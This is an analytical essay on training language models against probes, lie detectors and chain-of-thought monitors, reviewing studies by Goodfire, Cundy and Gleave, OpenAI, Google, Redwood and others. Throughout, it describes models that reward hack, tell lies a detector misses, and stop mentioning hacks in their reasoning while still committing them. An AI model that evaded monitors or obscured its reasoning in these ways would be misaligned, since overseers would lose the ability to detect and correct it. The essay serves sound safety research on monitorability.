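Suppose a network's reward is the negative of a probe's score, and the network writes toxic replies, which score +2, as often as polite ones, which score −2. Its expected reward is 0. Cutting the toxic share from 50% to 40% raises the expected reward to 0.4, but so does lowering every score by 0.4 without changing the replies.

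Policy-gradient methods, the usual way to train language models by reinforcement learning, follow only the first term. Since ∇π(y) equals π(y) · ∇log π(y), they can estimate this term by sampling replies from the network and averaging

r(y) · ∇log π(y)

Here r(y) is just a number. By contrast, the harmfulness experiments on the loss route held the text fixed and followed only the second term.

The readings can still drift when the second term is dropped, as they can under any training, because the weights that produce the text also produce the activations. But the update does not reward this drift. Many methods also subtract the average reward of several replies to the same prompt, so a shift that lowers every reply's score equally cancels out.

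### Scoring with a frozen copy

If the probe runs on a frozen copy of the network, the score r(y) depends only on the text y and not on θ, so the second term is exactly zero.

Prasad and colleagues run their probes on a frozen copy of the model, which keeps the reward the same function of the text throughout training. They say the frozen copy is why no gradient can flow through the probes, but ordinary policy-gradient training wouldn't send a gradient through them even without the copy.

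One reason to train on a probe is that activations might reveal a bad process behind an acceptable output. A frozen copy is stable, but it cannot reveal this about the network being trained, because it processes only the words that network writes. If the network writes an honest-looking answer for a dishonest reason, the answer gets the same score as if anyone else had written it.

### Byrnes's argument about closing the loop

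Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, uses the human brain to argue that a reward can depend on internal states without corrupting them. People can feel distress merely because they believe that a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward must respond to the contents of its learned model of the world. In his account, the brain stores beliefs and desires separately, and prediction errors update beliefs while rewards update desires. Because rewards do not directly change beliefs, no gradient pushes beliefs into a form that the reward system cannot read.

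Language models have no such division, and Byrnes thinks the straightforward version of this training is almost certainly a very bad idea for them. Running the probe on a frozen copy of the model partly makes up for this, because the reward cannot change the activations that the probe reads. But it does not separate beliefs from desires inside the network being trained.

On 13 February 2026 Byrnes added a correction. Suppose a deception probe feeds into the reward, and the system already has two plans available: (A) deceive in a way that triggers the probe, and (B) deceive in a way that doesn't. Training doesn't directly create plan B, but if the system happens to try B, it avoids the penalty, and the policy gradient makes B more likely next time. A plan partway to B may earn part of the reward, so training can also reach B in steps.

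This happens because the first term of the gradient raises the probability of any reply that scores well, including replies that the probe scores too highly. How often such replies occur by chance therefore matters a great deal. If the rate is one in 10,000, a run that scores 150,000 replies will reward about 15 of them, and a run that scores 12 million will reward about 1,200. Two experiments described below scored roughly 150,000 and 12 million replies.

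### Goodfire's hallucination study

Prasad and colleagues at Goodfire trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google chat model, to repair its own false claims, or hallucinations. They used about 20,000 questions in fields such as medicine, law and history. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, searched the web to check about 5 million claims in Gemma's answers and found no support for 23% of them.

The researchers used these labels to fit two probes, one that locates each claim in an answer and one that estimates whether the claim is false. When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma has to maintain, correct or retract it. Two more probes, one for corrections and one for retractions, score the result to provide the reward. Gemma gets no reward for maintaining a claim. The frozen original model also checks that each attempt is readable and specific. All four probes are small attention networks, which are more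 flexible than linear probes.

The full system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. The reduction has three parts:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims unaided | 10 |
| Corrections inserted into an answer make the rest of it more accurate | 35 |
| Corrections and retractions resolve the flagged claims | 13 |

The headline figure is therefore for a model running with probes that monitor its writing. It makes 32 attempts at each repair and keeps the one the probes score highest. Without the probes, the trained model made 15.8 false claims per answer, down from 17.5, out of about 63 claims.

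Much of the benefit did not require training. When the same probes flagged the original model's claims and it inserted its own corrections, false claims fell by about 31%. By the paper's detailed figures, the trained model reached a reduction of about 57% with a single attempt at each repair, so training added roughly 25 percentage points. Ordinary fine-tuning on the examples used to fit the reward probes gave a 39% reduction, in a single run, and did not lower the model's unaided rate of false claims.

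The model did get much better at repairing false claims. In one attempt, the trained model properly corrected or retracted 52% of the false claims the probes flagged, compared with 17% for the original model.

The model also learned to exploit a flaw in the reward. The probes mistakenly flag about one true claim per answer. The original model stood by 37% of these claims, but the trained model stood by none, because it was never rewarded for maintaining a claim. The 58% figure already counts the resulting errors. In about 3% of answers, a mistaken repair disrupted the rest of the text. In one answer, the model correctly repaired a detail of *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real court case, and later wrote that it had never heard of the case.

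### Whether Goodfire's probes still worked

The probes that find false claims worked almost as well on the trained model as on the original. At a fixed threshold, they caught 62% of the original model's false claims and 61% of the trained model's. However, the probes only selected which claims the model practised on, and the reward never depended on their scores.

The two reward probes are the more important test, because the model was trained on their grades. Prasad and colleagues used them to pick the best of 32 repairs by the trained model. The chosen repairs succeeded 55.5% of the time when the probes ran on the frozen copy's activations and 55.3% when they ran on the trained model's own. The researchers conclude that the probes rank repairs equally well on either model.

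This test could easily miss a loss of probe accuracy. A single attempt by the trained model already succeeded 52% of the time, so picking among 32 attempts added only about three points. A probe that had lost half its usefulness might have lowered the result by one or two points. Measuring the reward probes' AUC on the trained model's repairs would be a more sensitive test.

Prasad and colleagues also interpret the result as evidence that changing behaviour is far easier than changing representations. But the reward came from a frozen copy of the model, so a changed representation would not have raised the reward by itself. The experiment could therefore show only whether the model would learn to write text that fooled the probes, not which change was easier.

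### How much pressure the model was under

Training lasted 360 steps with 32,768 graded repairs in each, or about 11.8 million in total. It also had a large effect. When the researchers used the probes to pick the best of 256 repairs by the original model, the success rate rose from 17% to 34%, well short of the 52% that the trained model reached in one attempt. (When Gemma graded its own repairs in writing instead, picking the best of 256 gave only 22%, so the activations held information that the model did not put into words.)

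Other settings limited how much training could change the model. The learning rate was one millionth, and a KL divergence penalty grew as the model's next-word predictions moved away from those of a reference copy. But the researchers replaced the reference with the current model after 192 steps, which let the model change further.

The trained model's ordinary answers stayed close to the original's. It gave each token in the original's factual claims a probability only 1–2% lower on average. This comparison doesn't cover the repairs, where the reward applied and the model probably changed much more.

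Most of the improvement came by step 300, but the rate of successful corrections was still rising at step 360. The run therefore stopped before genuine improvement had clearly run out. After that point, exploiting the probes' mistakes would be the main way left to raise the reward. The paper acknowledges that further optimisation might change the outcome.

Gemini graded the final results with the same prompts and tools that had produced the labels for fitting the probes, so a repair that exploited one of Gemini's errors would have counted as a success. The researchers checked more than 500 random examples from the labelling process by hand, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

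Goodfire has a commercial interest in the result. On 5 February 2026 it announced a new funding round and published its essay on using interpretability to guide training. According to AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools*, the company also has a tool, Silico, that helps AI teams investigate and debug their models. The paper reports several failures openly, but a longer run by an independent group would be stronger evidence.

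### Toxicity pairs picked by a probe

In Wehner and Fritz's DPO runs, probes stayed more accurate when a probe, rather than a text classifier, picked the pairs of replies used for training. The gap was wider in a further run with ten probes. The toxicity rates favour the classifier because it was also used to measure the final toxicity.

| Pairs picked by | Toxicity rate | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, retrained probes | Approximate standard error of the last AUC |
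|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 0.11 | 0.866 | 0.770 | 0.086 |
| One probe | 0.14 | 0.938 | 0.926 | 0.049 |
| Ten probes, averaged | 0.15 | 0.994 | 0.992 | 0.016 |

The standard errors assume that each AUC comes from the 100 test replies.

Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO gives the network an incentive to keep the features that the probe reads. To prefer the chosen reply, the network has to distinguish it from the rejected one, and the probe's score separated the two. They argue that this incentive is missing when a classifier picks the pairs.

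Their procedure suggests a simpler explanation for why the probes survived. The original model wrote all the candidate replies, and the probe scored them once, before training began. For each pair, DPO then minimised

−log σ(β · [log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))])

where y⁺ is the chosen reply, y⁻ is the rejected one, π₀ gives the original model's probabilities, σ is the logistic function and β was 0.1. Neither the activations nor the probe's w appears in this loss. If the probe and the classifier had picked the same pairs, the two runs would have had exactly the same objective. The network could not gain anything by hiding toxicity from the probe or by keeping it readable, so it is unsurprising that the training probe kept its AUC of 0.977.

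This doesn't explain why the classifier's run did more damage, which must be due to the choice of texts or to chance. The pairs the probe picked differ along w in the original network, so learning to prefer one reply to the other may strengthen the feature that w measures. A weaker version of Wehner and Fritz's explanation could still be right.

But the classifier's run also left fewer toxic replies. If the researchers fitted the retrained probes on 500 replies, as they did the original ones, only about 55 were toxic, compared with about 115 before training. A probe fitted to so few toxic examples would probably be worse even if the representation had not changed.

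Chance could also account for much of the gap. The retrained probes' AUC differed by 0.156 between the one-probe and classifier runs, with a standard error of about 0.10. The difference between the ten-probe and classifier runs was 0.222, about 2.5 standard errors, which is harder to attribute to chance. But each run used a single random seed, and these standard errors leave out variation between training runs.

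In the supervised runs, where the gradient did pass through the probe, the penalty had little effect on toxicity, and using ten probes instead of one did not help. The probe used in training also lost some accuracy. Wehner and Fritz suspect that the direct gradient let the network partly evade the probe.

A much stronger penalty hardly helped. In a separate comparison, the researchers used ten probes in turn and raised λ from 1 to 10, 100 and 1,000. The toxicity rates were 0.37, 0.36, 0.32 and 0.34, compared with 0.40 without a penalty. We would expect this if the gradient follows only the second term.

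### Lie detectors that label training data

A model can still learn to evade a probe when no gradient passes through the probe. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, used a detector only to label data, and some of their models still learned to lie in ways the detector missed.

The dataset has about 65,000 examples, each with a truthful and a deceptive reply to the same question. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The researchers used 5% of the examples to fit a linear probe to the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The probe had an AUC of 0.993. They varied its recall, the share of lies it caught, by moving its threshold.

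Simulated labellers then chose between the two replies in each remaining example. A truthful reply was worth 1, a lie that the detector caught was worth −1, and a lie that it missed was worth 2. The labellers preferred a missed lie to the truth 73% of the time. These values deliberately reward undetected lies, to represent cheap labellers who like a pleasing falsehood unless the detector sends it to a more careful reviewer.

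The researchers did not use the detector again during training. DPO used the labelled pairs directly. The other method, GRPO, is a form of reinforcement learning that compares several replies to the same prompt (here, eight). It needs a score for every new reply, so the researchers first trained a reward model on the labels.

| Training method | Detector's recall | KL weight β | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
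| GRPO | 95% | Default (0.1) | 8% of replies were lies |
| GRPO | 57% | Default (0.1) | 93% were lies, nearly all undetected |
| GRPO | About 70% | Below 0.05 | About 90% were undetected lies |
| GRPO | About 70% | Raised step by step | Lying fell towards zero |
| DPO | 82% | Default | 15% were lies |

The original Llama model lied in 22% of its replies on this dataset, so the more honest models in the table were an improvement on it.

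With GRPO, the switch from mostly lying to mostly honest came at a recall somewhere between 60% and 75%. A model that couldn't tell which lies the detector would miss should have switched much earlier. If the detector catches a share q of lies, an average lie is worth

2(1 − q) − q = 2 − 3q

which is less than the 1 for a truthful reply whenever q is above one third. At a recall of 57% an average lie is worth only 0.29, yet the model lied almost all the time. It must have found the particular kinds of lie that the detector missed.

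High recall helps partly because it leaves few missed lies in the data, so the reward model is less able to learn what those lies have in common. A better reward model makes evasion easier. When Cundy and Gleave trained a reward model on the exact values instead of the labellers' choices, the language model trained with it became honest only above a recall of about 75%, compared with about 60% for the ordinary reward model. Language models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no clear trend with size, though all of them rarely lied when recall was above 90%.

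### Why the anchor and the algorithm matter

GRPO maximises the reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model. With unlimited training, the best possible model would give each reply a probability proportional to

π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β)

where π₀ now gives the reference model's probabilities and R(y) is the reward. A missed lie is worth 1 more than the truth, so its odds against the truth grow by a factor of exp(1/β). This factor is about 150 for β = 0.2, 22,000 for β = 0.1 and 500 million for β = 0.05. Suppose that the reference model writes one such lie for every 10,000 truthful replies. Lies would then remain rare at β = 0.2, become about twice as common as the truth at 0.1, and almost completely replace it at 0.05.

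The calculation shows why a modest change in β can determine the outcome, although real training falls short of this optimum and the reward model only approximates the intended values. β mattered much less at a recall of about 90%, where the reward model had few missed lies to learn from. The anchor also helped only because the reference model was fairly honest, since anchoring to a dishonest model would tend to preserve its dishonesty.

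With DPO, lying stayed below 25% at realistic levels of detector recall, and β made no significant difference. DPO trains a model on a fixed set of replies rather than on replies it generates during training, so the model cannot find Byrnes's plan B by chance and repeat it. Cundy and Gleave found that the model's rate of lying rose gradually as the labellers preferred more lies, which suggests that it learned their general preference for lies rather than the detector's weaknesses. Wehner and Fritz also used DPO, so their good results are weak evidence about training in which a model explores.

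Goodfire's model did explore, and its KL weight was only 0.02, although the two studies' weights are not directly comparable because their rewards differ. The incentives probably mattered more. Cundy and Gleave's experiment rewarded an undetected lie more than the truth, whereas in Goodfire's, a false correction that the probe missed got no more reward than a true one.

### What the lie detector could still detect

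Almost all the lies from the model trained with a detector recall of 57% scored below the detector's threshold, but many scored well above typical honest replies. A lower threshold would have caught many of them but raised more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave ran the detector on the original model's activations as it processed the trained model's replies, so this test doesn't show whether the detector still worked on the trained model's own activations.

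In these experiments, a reviewer checked every reply that the detector flagged, so the model never lost reward for telling the truth. Cundy and Gleave also tried penalising all flagged replies without review. In preliminary runs, the models were still mostly honest when the detector's recall was 80–90%, but lying increased again above 90%. A detector set to catch nearly every lie also flags more truthful replies, and these false alarms may have helped the reward model learn what the detector responds to.

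## Monitors that read a model's written reasoning

Cundy and Gleave's lie detector read activations, but many developers have a second model read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. This monitor reads only text, so its score for a given text stays the same throughout training, like the score of a probe that runs on a frozen copy of the model. But the model's reasoning can change without the behaviour that the monitor has to detect changing too. For example, a model that writes code can stop mentioning a shortcut in its reasoning and still take it in the code.

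Training shapes a model's written reasoning to help produce a highly rewarded output, and a monitor then uses that reasoning to predict something about the output. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary training need not preserve details that matter only to a monitor. The reasoning is also incomplete to begin with. *An AI's "thinking" text* (Naru News, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic slipped hints about the answer into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, its reasoning acknowledged the hint only about a quarter of the time.

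### How much the reasoning adds

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, define what a monitor gains from the reasoning. Let X be the prompt, Z the reasoning, O the output and Y the property of interest, such as whether the output is a reward hack. The gain is

δ = (accuracy from X and Z) − (accuracy from X alone)

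for the best possible monitor in each case.

Suppose that a model hacks in 40% of its answers, whatever the prompt. A monitor that reads only the prompt does best by never raising an alarm, which makes it right 60% of the time. If the reasoning mentions 90% of the hacks and never mentions one falsely, a monitor that reads it is right 96% of the time, so δ is 36 percentage points. If training cuts the share of hacks mentioned to 30%, accuracy falls to 72% and δ to 12 points, even though the prompts, the monitor and the rate of hacking are the same. This is the Lucas problem again, because δ depends on the model that training produces.

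Anwar and colleagues prove that δ is at most

√(2 · I(Y; Z | X))

where I(Y; Z | X) is the conditional mutual information, or how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about Y for somebody who already knows the prompt. The limit is loose (it allows about 50 points in the second case above), but it is zero when the reasoning contains no information about Y. Information about the output is not enough by itself. Since Y depends only on the prompt and the output,

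I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | X, Y)

and all of the information could be in the last term. For instance, the reasoning might reveal which functions the code will use but not whether the code is a hack.

A real monitor also makes mistakes that the best possible one would not. It may fail to recognise a hack even when given the output, or it may predict the wrong output from the reasoning. Training the model can make these wrong predictions more common even if the monitor stays the same, because training changes what the model does after writing the same reasoning.

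### OpenAI's test of a penalty on reasoning

In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published the experiment that much of the later work builds on. A model solved coding tasks in which it could earn the reward by cheating, for example by quitting the tests early so that they seemed to pass. According to Naru News, a monitor that saw only the model's actions caught 60% of the cases of this particular hack, while one that also read the reasoning caught 95%.

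The researchers then trained a different model with a penalty for reasoning that the monitor flagged. This model still hacked, but less often, and it no longer mentioned the hacks in its reasoning. The 95% comes from another model, so it can't be used as a baseline for measuring how much the penalty reduced detection.

The result confirmed an earlier prediction. *The Most Forbidden Technique* quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, recalling that people at the company had discussed since at least 2023 whether training away bad thoughts would merely hide them.

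Anwar and colleagues report detection rates for a similar experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Each coding task had two visible tests and one hidden test. Code that passed only the visible tests earned the full task reward, and a monitor's verdict on the model's reasoning also affected the total reward. After this training, the model hacked in 86.3% of its answers. A monitor that read only the reasoning flagged 1.4% of the hacks and 2.9% of the other answers, so a flagged answer was somewhat less likely to be a hack than an unflagged one. The researchers deliberately selected a checkpoint that hacked often and rarely revealed it, so these rates show how badly detection can fail and can't be used to estimate how often it fails.

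In their earlier paper, Anwar and colleagues found that reasoning can become obscure even when nothing in training puts pressure on it. They also trained a Qwen model on hard mathematics problems where any negative number earned as much reward as the right answer. When they added a monitor's verdict to the reward, the model learned to write reasoning that looked genuine while its answers still exploited this flaw in the reward.

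### An accidental penalty at Google

A similar case arose by accident at Google. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts also covered the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the longer account in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

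| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Frequency of hacking-related terms | Down 61% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Hacking probably rose by about a quarter during the run, but anyone judging by the words in the reasoning would have concluded that it had fallen by more than half.

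If the number of hacks rose by 26%, the number that the model mentioned fell by about 10%, much less than the 61% drop in the count of terms. For every 100 hacks at the start, there were 126 at the end. The model mentioned 89 of the first 100 and about 80 of the later 126, so the number it left unmentioned rose from 11 to about 46. It may have discussed hacks more briefly in its reasoning, or in words that the count did not include.

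Most hacks were therefore still visible. The recall of a monitor that caught every mentioned hack and no others would have fallen from 88.8% at the start to 63.6% at the end. Google also had a comparable run, close to a matched control, in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This makes the penalty the likely cause of the drop, although the number of mentions also depends on how many hacks there are, and two small runs could differ by chance.

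### Pressure that arrives through the output

Baker and colleagues proposed keeping reasoning readable by training only against monitors that cannot see it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) showed that this isn't always enough, because training on the output alone can still obscure the reasoning in two ways.

A model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may generalise and start to write safe-looking reasoning too. The same weights produce both, so an update that changes the style of one can change the other.

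The other is a consequence of how reinforcement learning assigns credit. A model writes its reasoning z first and then an output o that depends on it, so the probability of the whole text is π(z) · π(o | z). With a reward r(o) that depends only on the output, the policy gradient averages

r(o) · ∇log π(z) + r(o) · ∇log π(o | z)

The left-hand term reinforces whatever reasoning came before a rewarded output. Suppose a model writes innocent-looking and suspicious-looking reasoning equally often, and the output monitor approves 80% of outputs that follow innocent-looking reasoning but only 50% of those that follow suspicious-looking reasoning. If approval gives a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.65. Innocent-looking reasoning gets 0.15 more than average and suspicious-looking reasoning gets 0.15 less, so training favours innocent-looking reasoning even though the monitor never reads the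 reasoning. This is harmless if innocent-looking reasoning leads to better behaviour, but some of the approved outputs may only look safe.

The paper introduces two mitigations and reports that they gave a better trade-off between monitorability and task performance than regular training. The equation suggests that dropping the left-hand term for any penalty on the output could remedy the problem of credit. That would not prevent generalisation, because the right-hand term still changes weights that the model uses to write its reasoning. Using separate weights for the reasoning and the output would address generalisation more directly.

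Even an anchor can put pressure on the reasoning. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, told models about weaknesses in a coding environment and asked them not to exploit these, but the models learned to do so during reinforcement learning. The reasoning matched the hacks in a run without a KL penalty, but not in a run with one. A plausible explanation is that the reference model rarely wrote about hacking, so the penalty discouraged such reasoning while the reward still favoured the hacks. The anchors in earlier sections mostly helped, whereas this one may have done harm, though one run of each kind is only tentative evidence.

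Reasoning can also become less informative as models improve. OpenAI measures controllability, which is how well a model can follow instructions about what its reasoning should look like. A model that can do this might also be able to keep incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instructions 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. OpenAI staff attribute Astra's lower monitorability to greater capability rather than to direct pressure on the reasoning.

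OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle* (2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase controllability. Better pretraining and some architecture changes also let models solve more problems without written reasoning. The researchers call both measures imperfect proxies, but expect monitoring to get harder as models become more capable. If monitors detect less in a newer generation of models, that is therefore weak evidence that anyone penalised the reasoning.

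### Accidental grading at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI has a policy against grading a model's reasoning during reinforcement learning. In 2026, OpenAI used a new automated scan and found that it had accidentally done so while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.1 Instant through GPT-5.4 Instant. Graders, the language models whose scores feed into the reward, could read the reasoning. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability but said it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

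Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines the tests behind that conclusion. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, saw a draft of OpenAI's report and got some of it changed. OpenAI compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that could not. The two kinds of grader agreed about as often as two graders that could not see the reasoning but had slightly different prompts. OpenAI also found that a monitorability score stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. It reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but did not rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

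Finally, OpenAI ran experiments that deliberately put pressure on the reasoning. All but one of the experiments applied this pressure to more samples than the training of any affected model had. The properties the researchers looked at, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, did not change substantially.

Redwood mostly agrees with OpenAI and says the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused. But the tests could miss a small, specific change. Two graders with different prompts might disagree 3% of the time, so the comparison can't rule out that seeing the reasoning changed 1% of the scores. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's trajectories, or complete attempts at a task. If the training run contained ten trillion tokens, as Redwood supposes it might have, and 1% of those scores changed, the pressure would have reached about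 1.5 billion tokens. That could be more than in almost any published experiment on the subject.

In Redwood's main example, the model mentions a misaligned goal, such as seeking power, in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader gives those a lower reward. That would be 15 in every million trajectories overall (Redwood's figure is ten times too high because of an arithmetic error). Over a long training run, the model might learn not to mention the goal while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same.

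A general monitorability score would probably not show this change. If a model mentions such a goal in one trajectory in 1,000, a test with 1,000 trajectories has a 37% chance of containing no mention, and a test with 3,000 still has a 5% chance. Finding no mentions after training would therefore be weak evidence of a change, and researchers would notice their absence only if they were looking for this kind of remark.

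Redwood puts the chance that training suppressed remarks of this kind at perhaps 3%. If it did, Redwood expects that the reasoning would still reveal most attempts to do damage, but the developers would lose evidence about the model's goals. Redwood also thinks that spillover from outputs, or fine-tuning on text from earlier models, could plausibly have affected the reasoning more than the accidental grading did.

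Anthropic has made similar mistakes more than once. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had already affected Opus 4.6 in less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training.

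Redwood suggests that reading 100 random inputs to the reward function would probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of inputs contained reasoning, the chance of seeing none would be 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02%. The same check would miss an error in 0.01% of samples about 99% of the time. A more scalable test is to change only the reasoning in saved trajectories and see whether the reward changes.

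These checks show whether the reward depended on the reasoning, but not what the model learned. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Anthropic's models put significantly less of their thinking into their written reasoning than OpenAI's do. He suspects that training in effect put pressure on the written reasoning, but doesn't think the accidents were the main cause. He argues that Anthropic's models don't distinguish sharply between reasoning and output and sometimes think in the output, so pressure on one also affects the other.

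A commenter on the post quotes a statement that the error was confined to computer use through a graphical interface, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering environments, and asks whether controllability differs between those domains and software tasks. This comparison would use the same model as its own control. Any difference would still need checking against a model without the error, because the domains may differ anyway. Finding no difference could mean that the effect had spread to every domain.

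### When the two rewards conflict

Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed an explanation for why pressure on reasoning does harm in some cases and not in others. They divide the reward into one part that depends only on the reasoning text and another that depends only on the output. The text reward changes the words the model writes, while the output reward changes the computations it needs to carry out. They assume that the reasoning is transparent at the start and that the model does important work in it.

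The reward on the written reasoning and the reward on the output are in conflict if reasoning that scores well cannot describe the computations that earn a high output reward. They are orthogonal if some reasoning can score well and also describe those computations. For example, a model rewarded for writing in capital letters can still describe a hack in capital letters. The rewards are aligned if writing high-scoring reasoning requires computations that also improve the output, as when a grader rewards sound steps in a derivation.

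The researchers classified pairs of rewards before training to predict their effect on monitorability. They tested the predictions on two tasks, one where a model could insert a backdoor into code and one where it had to track a series of coin flips. Monitorability fell sharply under conflicting rewards and stayed high under the others. Conflicting rewards were also harder to optimise, which may explain why some experiments that put optimisation pressure on the reasoning found no harm.

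The table gives this classification for the cases above and for a length penalty that Anwar and colleagues tested on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI.

| Case | Pressure on the reasoning | Relation to the output reward | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Penalty from a monitor | In conflict | Hacks became rarer but went unmentioned |
| Google's small run | Penalty for shortcuts, by accident | In conflict | Unmentioned share of hacks more than tripled |
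| Length penalty | Reward for short reasoning | In conflict if the model has to omit steps that it uses | Small loss |
| OpenAI's accidental grading | Graders could read the reasoning | Probably orthogonal for most trajectories | No measured loss |
| Output supervision | None directly | Not covered | Loss possible |

The first two rows fit well, but this is an easy test because the outcomes were known before anyone classified the rewards. The length penalty shows that a conflict can vary in degree. A language model rated the reasoning from 0 to 4 for completeness and readability, and the average rating on a set of hard science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48 after 200 steps of training. A length penalty did much more damage in DeepMind's coin-flip task, because it forced the model to use ambiguous abbreviations.

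OpenAI's case shows that the account can be hard to apply. A grader that rewards good work may be orthogonal to nearly everything a model writes, but conflict with the output reward in the rare trajectories where the model works towards a bad goal. Redwood's example is a conflict of this kind. A developer who classified the reward for a whole environment would miss it, and would have to know what the model might write to find it. For Anthropic's errors, the classification depends on what the exposed reward functions penalised. The account also doesn't cover how much training it takes for a conflict to do damage, which is the main uncertainty in both companies' cases.

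The account does not currently cover spillover, because no reward depends on the reasoning text. A natural extension would count the average reward of the outputs that follow a piece of reasoning as an indirect reward for that reasoning. In the example with approval rates of 80% and 50%, this indirect reward favours innocent-looking text, and it conflicts with the task reward if the model earns more by hacking. The extension would cover spillover from how credit is assigned, but not from generalisation through shared weights.

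### Rewarding informative reasoning

If conflict does the damage, a reward that favours informative reasoning should be safer than one that penalises particular thoughts. Anwar and colleagues tried to repair degraded reasoning with such a reward. For each prompt, the model writes n pairs of reasoning and output. The reward for pair i is

rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) · [log π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log((1/n) Σₖ π(oᵢ | x, zₖ))]

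where x is the prompt and |oᵢ| is the length of the output. It compares how probable the output is after its own reasoning with its average probability after all n pieces of reasoning for that prompt. With four pairs, suppose that an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after each of the other three. The average is 0.35, so the reward is log(0.8/0.35) ≈ 0.83 before dividing by length. If the reasoning makes no difference to the output, the reward is zero.

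The method needs no labels or monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to evade. The researchers also penalised the model for changing which outputs follow a given piece of reasoning, so it incurs a penalty if it raises its reward by giving old wording a new, private meaning. They applied the method to the Qwen model that had been trained under pressure from a monitor. The last column of the table multiplies the hacking rate by the share of hacks that the monitor missed.

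| Model | Hacks | Correct code | Recall on hacks | False alarms | Undetected hacks per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 85 |
| Reward alone, 3 runs | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% | 5 |
| Reward and penalty, 5 runs | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% | 17 |

The reward alone left the fewest undetected hacks, but the monitor falsely flagged a fifth of the answers that weren't hacks, and only about a fifth of the code was correct. With the penalty, false alarms stayed rare and nearly half of the code was correct, though the monitor still missed most of the remaining hacks.

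Much of the improvement came from the model hacking less often. If the hacking rate had fallen to 26.6% but recall had stayed at 1.4%, about 26 hacks per 100 answers would have gone undetected. Less hacking therefore accounts for about 59 of the 68 fewer undetected hacks per 100 answers, and better detection for about nine.

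## Training a network towards a prescribed mechanism

Anwar and colleagues rewarded a model for reasoning that predicts its output, whatever computation the model uses. A developer can be more specific by first writing down the steps a network should follow, then training it until its internal parts behave like those steps.

### Swapping values between two inputs

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, introduced a method called interchange intervention training. It starts from a causal model, here a small program whose intermediate values have a known meaning. The developer assigns each intermediate value to a group of neurons. Each training step then works as follows:

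1. Pick two inputs, a base and a source.
2. Run the causal model on the base, but replace one intermediate value with the value it takes on the source. The result is the target.
3. Run the network on the source and save the activations of the neurons assigned to that value.
4. Run the network on the base, inserting the saved activations in place of its own.
5. Penalise the difference between the network's output and the target, and update the weights.

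The gradient flows back through both runs of the network, because the inserted activations came from the source.

The paper's smallest example is a network that computes whether two inputs are both true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, it calculates

H₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂

H₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂

output = H₁ + H₂ − 1

and a positive output means true. The network is right on all four possible inputs. The causal model copies x₁ into V₁ and x₂ into V₂, then returns "V₁ and V₂". The developer assigns H₁ to V₁ and H₂ to V₂.

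With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, swapping V₁ gives the causal model V₁ = 1 and V₂ = 1, so the target is true. The same swap in the network combines H₁ = 0.45 from the source with H₂ = 0.5 from the base, so the output is −0.05, which means false. No ordinary input puts the network in this state, so testing its answers on ordinary inputs would never reveal the mismatch.

There are 16 ordered pairs of inputs and two values to swap, which makes 32 possible swaps. The network's output differs from the causal model's on six of them, so its interchange accuracy, the share of swaps on which the two outputs match, is 81.25%.

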